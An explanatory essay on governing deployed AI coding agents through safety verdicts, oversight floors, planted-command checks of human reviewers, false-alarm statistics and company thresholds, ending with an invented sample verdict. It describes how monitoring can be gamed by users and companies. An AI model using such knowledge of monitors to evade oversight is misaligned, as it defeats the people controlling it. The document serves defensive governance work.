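The FDA lets medical device makers get some future changes approved in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass and the risks they might create. If a change passes, the maker can introduce it without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

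An AI company could plan its expansion the same way. In the running example, it could agree in advance to expand from 50,000 to 75,000 sessions a month once people watch at least 92% of them, which would keep total harm just under 100 units. But the FDA's plans cover only changes to the device. If hospitals use an unchanged device on many more patients for its approved purpose, or doctors begin to rely on it more, the maker doesn't need a new approval.

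UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, deals more directly with assumptions about use. Makers attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims in their safety case, each with a threshold that shows whether the claim still holds. For Uber's test cars, one indicator could have been how often operators looked at their phones. If Uber had regularly checked its recordings, it would probably have learned before the Tempe crash that it couldn't assume its operators were attentive. But UL 4600 lets makers choose the thresholds, so a careless company could choose ones that are easy to meet.

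In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose connecting such indicators to an AI company's safety case, so that software can flag claims that new measurements contradict. This could shorten the delay between a change in use and a new assessment from months to days. But the software can only check assumptions that somebody has written down and can measure.

### Gaming and false alarms

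People will find ways to meet a condition without providing the intended protection. Customers with a limit on the number of sessions can combine several short ones into a long one, so the company should count hours of agent work instead. If the software counts a session as watched whenever a window is open, people will leave the window open. The company can plant dangerous commands to check whether anybody is watching.

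A company can also avoid declaring that it has reached a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly because the old one encouraged this, since reaching a higher capability level could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A threshold is harder to avoid when it is a number that outsiders can check than when it depends on the judgment of the company that would have to add the safeguards or pause.

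Companies can also change their own rules as they approach a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. That same month, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

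OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then designated the model Critical on 1 September and said the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the rewrite isn't evidence that it wanted weaker rules. But the trigger would be easier to trust if OpenAI had finished the new rules before it had a model to apply them to.

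False alarms are a problem too, because people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of dangerous commands, and the company suspends its verdict if they catch fewer than 75% of the commands it plants in a week. With 200 planted commands, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 3.5% of weeks, or almost two a year. Ten triggers like this would cause about 18 false alarms a year. With 500 planted commands, a single trigger would cause a false alarm about once every seven years and would still almost always detect a fall to 70%.

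If a pause starts automatically unless somebody acknowledges the alert, people can't just ignore alerts. But they may start acknowledging them without reading them, much as users approve permission requests. A company should therefore have few triggers and record what people did about each alert.

### Competition and enforcement

A company that keeps its minimum level of oversight while competitors drop theirs may lose customers. Companies have accounted for this in their rules. OpenAI's rules, for example, allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from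 falling to the competitor's level, but the least careful company still influences how careful OpenAI has to be.

If Anthropic has a clear lead, it commits to delaying highly capable models until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it commits to matching them, and to delaying until it does. Competitive pressure is likely to be strongest when several companies are close together and some are careless. In that case Anthropic makes neither commitment, though it can still choose to pause.

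Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, because employees and customers prefer responsible companies. But he accepts that commercial pressure also works against safety, and wants laws that bind the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Competition may explain much of that difference, although Anthropic could also be starting with a short wait to see how well it works.

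A company that hosts its model can enforce many of the verdict's conditions on its customers. It can count sessions, block permissions and stop an agent that nobody is watching. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model's weights. Releasing the weights expands the model's use in a way the company can't reverse, so before the release, the verdict should already hold for use without these controls.

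Outsiders have more difficulty enforcing conditions on Anthropic. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review if a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In November, Anthropic said that its overall progress had met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 had not, so the first trigger may still not apply.

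Evaluators who work inside a company could check oversight records weekly instead of waiting for the next report. Amodei proposes giving them access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so an oversight floor in that framework would have some legal force. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so conditions that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not have the same force. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

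### A model verdict for a coding agent

The invented verdict below uses the same harm formula. In a normal month at full use, people watch 80% of sessions and prevent 80% of the harm in those they watch, so total harm is 90 units. If they prevent only 75%, total harm reaches the company's limit of 100.

> **Safety verdict for a coding agent, valid from 1 January to 31 March 2027**
>
> The agent does at most 20 units of harm per 10,000 sessions, and at most 100 units a month, while all the conditions in the table below hold. This verdict doesn't cover any other use. The company suspends it if use breaks any limit, if sessions double within 30 days, or if the agent causes a serious incident. It also suspends the verdict before giving the agent a new model or new tools. Within 24 hours of a suspension, or when the verdict expires, the company cuts use to 40,000 sessions a month and has people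 watch every session. The reviewers who watched 80% of 50,000 sessions can do this without extra staff. If too few are available, new sessions wait. The head of safety, who has no sales targets, can suspend the verdict alone, but an outside assessor with access to all the records must also agree to restore or renew it. Nobody may lower the oversight floor because of the agent's good record; the company must first test the agent at the proposed level of oversight and show that harm stays within the per-session and monthly limits.
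>
> | Condition | Limit | Check |
> |---|---|---|
> | Use, counting each hour of agent work as one session | At most 50,000 sessions a month | Daily count |
> | Oversight floor | People watch at least 80% of sessions | Daily count |
> | Quality of oversight | Reviewers prevent at least 75% of the harm in sessions they watch | 500 planted commands a week, adjusted because real ones are harder to catch |
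> | Harm without oversight | At most 50 units per 10,000 sessions | Isolated test before each renewal |
> | Permissions | No access to live databases, payments or outgoing messages | Software blocks access |
> | Tasks | Only code that a person tests before release | Random sample of 200 sessions a week |
> | Logging and monitoring | Running on every platform where people can use the agent | Daily automated test, monthly search for unlisted platforms |
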